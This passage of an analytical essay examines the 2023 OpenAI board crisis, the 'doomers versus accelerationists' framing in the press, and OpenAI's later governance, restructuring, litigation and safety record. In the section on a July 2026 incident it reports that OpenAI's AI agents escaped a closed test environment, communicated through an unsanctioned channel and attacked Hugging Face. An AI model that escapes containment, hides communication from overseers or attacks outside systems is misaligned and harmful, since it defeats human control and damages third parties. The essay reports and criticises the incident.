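Investors had a motive to blame the crisis on ideology. Khosla's firm owned part of OpenAI, and if the directors had acted on a misguided ideology, he could call for better directors without discussing whether Altman had been honest with them. Hendrix saw an advantage for OpenAI too, since the suspicion that its technology had frightened its own board made its products look powerful. These motives help explain why people repeated the story, but they don't show that it was false.

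The settlement seemed to confirm this account of the crisis, and Roose treated the new board as a victory for one vision over the other. But D'Angelo had voted to remove Altman and was still a director, so in Roose's terms he had been on both teams.

### Brooks's place in the sequence

Brooks's column appeared on 24 November, after the Atlantic article, The Economist's labels, Khosla's attack and Roose's verdict, so he cannot have originated the two-camps account. He instead described a conflict of motives that could exist within a single employee. But his title and his closing worry about "the pressures of go-go-go" fit the two-camps account, and someone who read only those might take the column for another version of it.

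The columnists at his newspaper gave different accounts of the crisis. Roose wrote of two teams. Maureen Dowd, in a column that The Irish Times (2023) carried on 3 December, wrote that Sutskever had joined "the doomers on the board". In a column of 22 November, reprinted in full in *Ezra Klein on AI* (Tony, 2023), Ezra Klein took the board's stated reason for firing Altman to be the real one. He thought Altman had communicated and acted in ways that made it hard for the directors to control the for-profit company, and he saw the pace of commercialisation as part of the problem. Of the four columnists, Klein came closest to what the directors later said under oath.

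Brooks's column seems to have attracted little response. The only substantial discussion found so far is a December 2023 blog post by Wladawsky-Berger, who presented Brooks's three desires and Roose's two visions together without noting the difference. He then compared the crisis with the history of the internet, which began as a government research project in 1969 and became commercial in the 1990s, when Netscape went public sixteen months after its founding. He drew a lesson about research and money from Brooks's column but hardly used it to discuss caution. No letters to the Times about the column have turned up, and it is unclear how often books and scholarly papers cite it.

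Syndication brought the column to readers abroad, but there is no evidence that the column popularised the two-camps account. Steinberg's phrase about the soul of Silicon Valley resembles Brooks's title, but she doesn't mention him, and newspapers have long used the phrase "fight for the soul of". The criticism of Brooks on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about AI, concerns his 2024 column. It shows how some forum readers regarded him, but not whether the earlier column was influential.

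### How well the two camps fit

Altman is the hardest person to assign to either side. He was a doomer if the word means someone who wants AI regulated because it could be catastrophic. In May 2023 he told Congress that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" and asked for specific rules. That month he also signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) recalled, and published a joint call with Brockman and Sutskever for the governance of superintelligence. Sutskever, the most prominent supporter of the firing, was therefore in public agreement six months earlier with the two men it most affected.

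Altman gave up little by doing any of this. The Economist pointed out that no company behind the extinction statement had paused its own work, and that strict rules might help early leaders against newcomers. Altman had also tweeted in 2022 that "you cannot outaccelerate me", although Steinberg acknowledged that he did not call himself e/acc. He was asking governments for caution while releasing products as fast as he could, so neither the safety label nor the acceleration label describes him fully.

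Mercatus Center's *The Fifth Wave* mocked the supposed gulf between the sides by saying that Altman and his allies believed AI was a terrifying threat to humanity, while the board believed it was a "super terrifying" one. The joke usefully corrects the idea that Altman's side had no fear of AI, but it exaggerates how alike the sides were. Altman also promised that AI would bring abundance, and people who share a fear can still disagree bitterly about whether to release a product next month.

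The Economist's account of the financial interests also complicates the story of safety against acceleration. It observed that doomers tended to be early leaders with proprietary models, while boomers tended to be smaller firms that were catching up and favoured open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse. By that test, all of OpenAI belonged with the doomers, and the crisis was a dispute within one camp. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay from September 2023, had already described more than two sides. It also observed that many researchers who feared AI in the far future were developing it at full speed.

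People close to the dispute rejected the two-camps version too. Klein said on a podcast with Roose and the journalist Casey Newton, excerpted in *The OpenAI Affair and the Nature of Business* (2023), that both sides had told him AI safety was not behind it, which he had at first refused to believe. Shear had already said something similar. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, noted that basically every party denied that one side had wanted to speed up and the other to slow down. The organisation had reason to welcome that denial, since the backlash was hurting effective altruism, but Altman's allies agreed without having that reason.

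Other critics thought the account left out what mattered most about AI. Helfrich, who works on technology ethics at the University of Edinburgh, objected that doomers and boomers both assume AGI is about to arrive. She did not share that assumption, and wanted regulators to deal with existing harms: distressing work for the people who clean up AI models, biased output, and heavy use of water and energy. Her point about present harms holds even if she was wrong about AGI. Prospect also described the crisis as doomers against accelerationists, but criticized both for neglecting the biases AI absorbs from its training text, much of it American and British. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* called the firing a religious schism and was more concerned with machines that replace or supervise workers. These objections are to the AI industry's priorities, and give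 little reason to doubt that the directors and Altman had fought over the industry's own concerns.

The complaint about power has more to do with the crisis itself. Hao told Hendrix that the main lesson was how few people had any say, since a handful of directors, and then a slightly larger group of investors and executives, made the decisions in private. She later wrote that both movements were "preaching from the same bible", since each claimed the moral authority to keep AI in the hands of its own adherents. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion article, called the outcome a victory for effective accelerationists but described very rich people overruling a nonprofit whose decision they disliked. That explains Altman's return better than a conflict between philosophies does, because investors could want him back without having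 any view on whether AI might cause human extinction.

Still, the two-camps account had some basis in fact. The staff did divide, and the founders of Anthropic, who took the danger from AI more seriously than Altman did, had already left over the split. Some employees who feared AI felt cheated by the company's success, Hao writes, because several of the methods behind its products had begun as safety projects. The directors also had safety concerns, which Hao later reported in The Atlantic after more than 90 interviews, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) still named AI safety as a particular concern behind the firing.

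The account is therefore most defensible as a claim about how much Altman's honesty mattered. Hao writes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei saw Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear as a danger to humanity, where others might have seen ordinary executive manoeuvring. Murati, who treated similar conduct as a management problem, wanted him to stay. Fear of AI may have made the directors less willing than she was to tolerate a chief executive they distrusted, though this explains D'Angelo less well, as he had no known tie to effective altruism.

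## Whether OpenAI kept the balance Brooks described

Brooks ended his November 2023 column by asking whether Altman would preserve the fruitful contradiction or give in to the pressure to go faster. Since then, court testimony, two agreements with state governments and a serious accident have made it possible to check who can overrule the chief executive, whether OpenAI still does research without a product in mind, and whether people worried about safety can delay a release.

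### Who can overrule the chief executive

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose, and to end the charity's control over it. Former employees campaigned against the plan, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed the company to change it. In May 2025 OpenAI decided to keep the charity in control, and it completed the revised restructuring on 28 October. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

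According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company at that point, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's stake has since fallen to about 22.5% and Microsoft's to 23.3%.

The Foundation's control of OpenAI does not depend on these percentages. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, the Foundation owns Class N shares that give its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation's board can also remove directors, though the memorandum does not describe that power as "sole". The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell major assets. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, pointed out that the Foundation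 could sell its entire ordinary stake and still control the company's board.

The attorneys general also won special rules for safety. When the company's directors decide safety or security questions, they may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it (see also Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings and must receive whatever its directors receive. That is a real improvement on November 2022, when the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, but Kolter still depends on managers to tell the directors the truth.

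Board membership is the weak point. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, are also directors of the company they are supposed to oversee. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and US government adviser whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline for adding a second independent director. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum. It also lists business ties: Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI, and Taylor runs a company that is an OpenAI partner. Such ties make a board less likely to challenge its chief executive, though they do not prove that a director would vote the wrong way on safety.

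Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooks the charity board's attempt in November 2023, when it fired Altman as chief executive of the business, but Altman's reinstatement supports his conclusion. The Foundation's directors still have the legal power to remove Altman. They would face the same resistance from staff and investors, who now have far more money at stake, and nobody has tested whether the directors could withstand it.

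### What the charity gave up

The restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits. All shareholders now own ordinary stock and gain in proportion to their holdings. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

If OpenAI merely becomes a very large company, the Foundation is better off than under the old rule, because it has a valuable stake now and need not wait for investors to reach their cap. If OpenAI comes to dominate the economy, which is the case the founders designed the cap for, the Foundation is much worse off. Once investors had reached the cap, the old rule would have given it every additional dollar of profit. With its present holding, it would get about 23 cents of each of those dollars, plus whatever the warrant yields.

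OpenAI stresses the size of the Foundation's endowment. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion and announced that it would commit $25 billion to health and to protecting society against AI's risks. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which valued its shares and rights to further shares at $167 billion at the end of 2025. The Foundation began that year with about $14 million on hand and made about $41 million in grants during it.

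At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that the charity had given up significant value in Microsoft's $10 billion investment of 2023 and in the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it got in return. Randall Jackson, a lawyer for OpenAI, answered that the charity's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that it could have had more money, according to The Mendocino Voice.

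Jackson's figure is credible, since investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and 22.5% of that is about $192 billion. But it does not rebut Schizer's criticism, because a charity can sell something for too little and still end up rich. Schizer's criticism is also open to question, because Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, he relied on facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume, and he could not value OpenAI's technology. The 2025 deal also received more scrutiny than he suggested. Independent financial advisers assisted OpenAI's board, and Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the terms.

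On 18 May, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year time limit for suing, so it did not have to decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity's purpose. The verdict therefore does not prove that OpenAI kept to its mission, but Altman's critics cannot fairly say that he merely escaped liability, because Musk had not proved his case.

### Research and the people who do it

The scientist's desire to discover that Brooks described has plainly survived at OpenAI. In late 2026 the company published AI-generated work on hundreds of open mathematical problems, including one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. These results aren't products OpenAI can sell, though they do advertise its models. There seems to be no public figure for how much OpenAI spends on research unrelated to its products, so it is impossible to say whether that research's share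 of spending has shrunk.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI and testified for Musk's side, told the jury that the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products. She belonged to the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, including the risk that a few companies would gain too much power. Another team, Superalignment, worked on keeping future AI systems under human control. OpenAI closed Superalignment in May 2024, when its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, left the company. It closed AGI Readiness that October. The Mendocino Voice's report of her testimony dates both closures to the end of 2024, which is too late for Superalignment.

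OpenAI told members of the teams they could look for other jobs in the company, so closing a team did not necessarily end its work. Campbell left because she saw no job there that would let her continue hers. She said the mission would be difficult to achieve without such work. OpenAI has since closed two more groups, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. It closed Preparedness shortly before the accident of July 2026.

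Under cross-examination, Campbell was asked by OpenAI's lawyer whether developing AI required massive computing power of the kind Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said that the mission did not necessarily. Her answer is central to Brooks's idea because it implies that much of the commerce was optional. OpenAI justifies combining charity and commerce by arguing that only a company with large revenues can afford to build AGI and make it safe. But its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, whoever builds it, and in its charter it promises to stop competing with a careful rival that gets close first and to help it instead. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman took the opposite view to Campbell, saying that he saw no other way OpenAI could have got where it is and that its structure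 had changed repeatedly around an "invariant" mission.

OpenAI's dismissal of safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in October 2026 bears more directly on the culture Brooks admired. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of that summer's accident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside research group that OpenAI had asked to audit it. OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and, according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), called this a "breach of trust". They replied that the company had put its corporate interests before safety.

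Forlini (2026) reported the accounts of the three fired safety team members in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, orally and not in writing, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". OpenAI told Forlini there had been a pattern of misconduct and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the accident. Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. All three denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press.

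Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the matter. A company has to be able to dismiss people who misuse confidential information, and Wang's own account confirms that she had access she no longer needed. But OpenAI has given no specific reasons in public, just as the board gave none when it fired Altman. The three also wrote that colleagues had become afraid to speak. If that is true, it matters for Brooks's case, because he was impressed in 2023 that employees signed up freely to talk to a journalist.

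Mark Chen, one of those employees, had worried about safety on the day DALL-E 2 came out and is now OpenAI's chief research officer. His promotion slightly supports Brooks's hope that people with mixed motives could run the company, though it does not show whether or how he acts on his worries.

### Whether safety can delay a release

Kolter testified in May 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He recalled no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, welcomed this testimony but noted that OpenAI has not disclosed when the delays happened or why. It found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. Taylor had testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a grantmaking organisation, which is an odd description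 of a body whose committee can stop a release. If the directors come to share that view, OpenAI would keep a rich charity and a rich company but lose the oversight that made combining them a contradiction.

Two months after Kolter's testimony, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The coalition's review describes about 1,200 AI agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they were not supposed to have. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Staff had noticed agents communicating in May, and on 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The company took a week to realise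 its own models were behind the attack.

This was a serious failure of caution, but it is unclear whether commerce caused it. The staff may have misunderstood what they were seeing, and models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into outside systems. OpenAI also has not explained what the safety committee knew beforehand.

OpenAI then paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, OpenAI attributed the pause to the accident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety rules. It restarted its largest training run ten days later. The safety rules did not yet specify safeguards for a model at the Critical level, so OpenAI had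 to devise them as it went along. By 11 September the model was on sale as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI also began to write down stricter practices. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The paper admitted that documentation as rigorous as that used in aviation or nuclear power was still an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life: closed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use the model, and protection against misuse after release.

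OpenAI gave up training time for safety when it paused in August, and that is better evidence than any interview of how much its staff care. The pause is weaker evidence that the company would give up profit, since a purely commercial firm might also have stopped after its models broke into another company's systems. The pause was also short, and Astra went on sale soon afterward.

### The commercial record

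OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and about $50 billion in 2026. Its valuation has risen roughly tenfold from the $86 billion set in the share sale that Altman's firing interrupted. It still lost an estimated $9 billion in 2025, so it needs both customers and new investors. In June 2026 it filed confidentially to go public (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*), and in September Altman confirmed that it would not list before 2027.

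The August pause looks small against this growth, and no known delay has made OpenAI lose its place among the leading companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had raised the possibility at a staff meeting of a joint safety pause with rival companies. At the time, demand for Astra was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company that cannot serve all its customers gives up less by waiting. Still, Altman's proposal addresses the difficulty Brooks saw in 2023, that a company in a race finds it hard to slow down alone.

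Much of the pressure for caution now comes from outside OpenAI. The 42 attorneys general are investigating user safety, data practices and child protection. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported in November that Delaware, which had approved the restructuring a year earlier, had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. California and the Federal Trade Commission have also opened inquiries. OpenAI slowed down while officials were watching it closely, so it is hard to tell how much of its restraint came from Altman or from the culture Brooks had described.

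A stock market listing would bring in shareholders who expect returns and have no part in choosing the directors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm publicly that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's right to block a release would remain in place after a listing.
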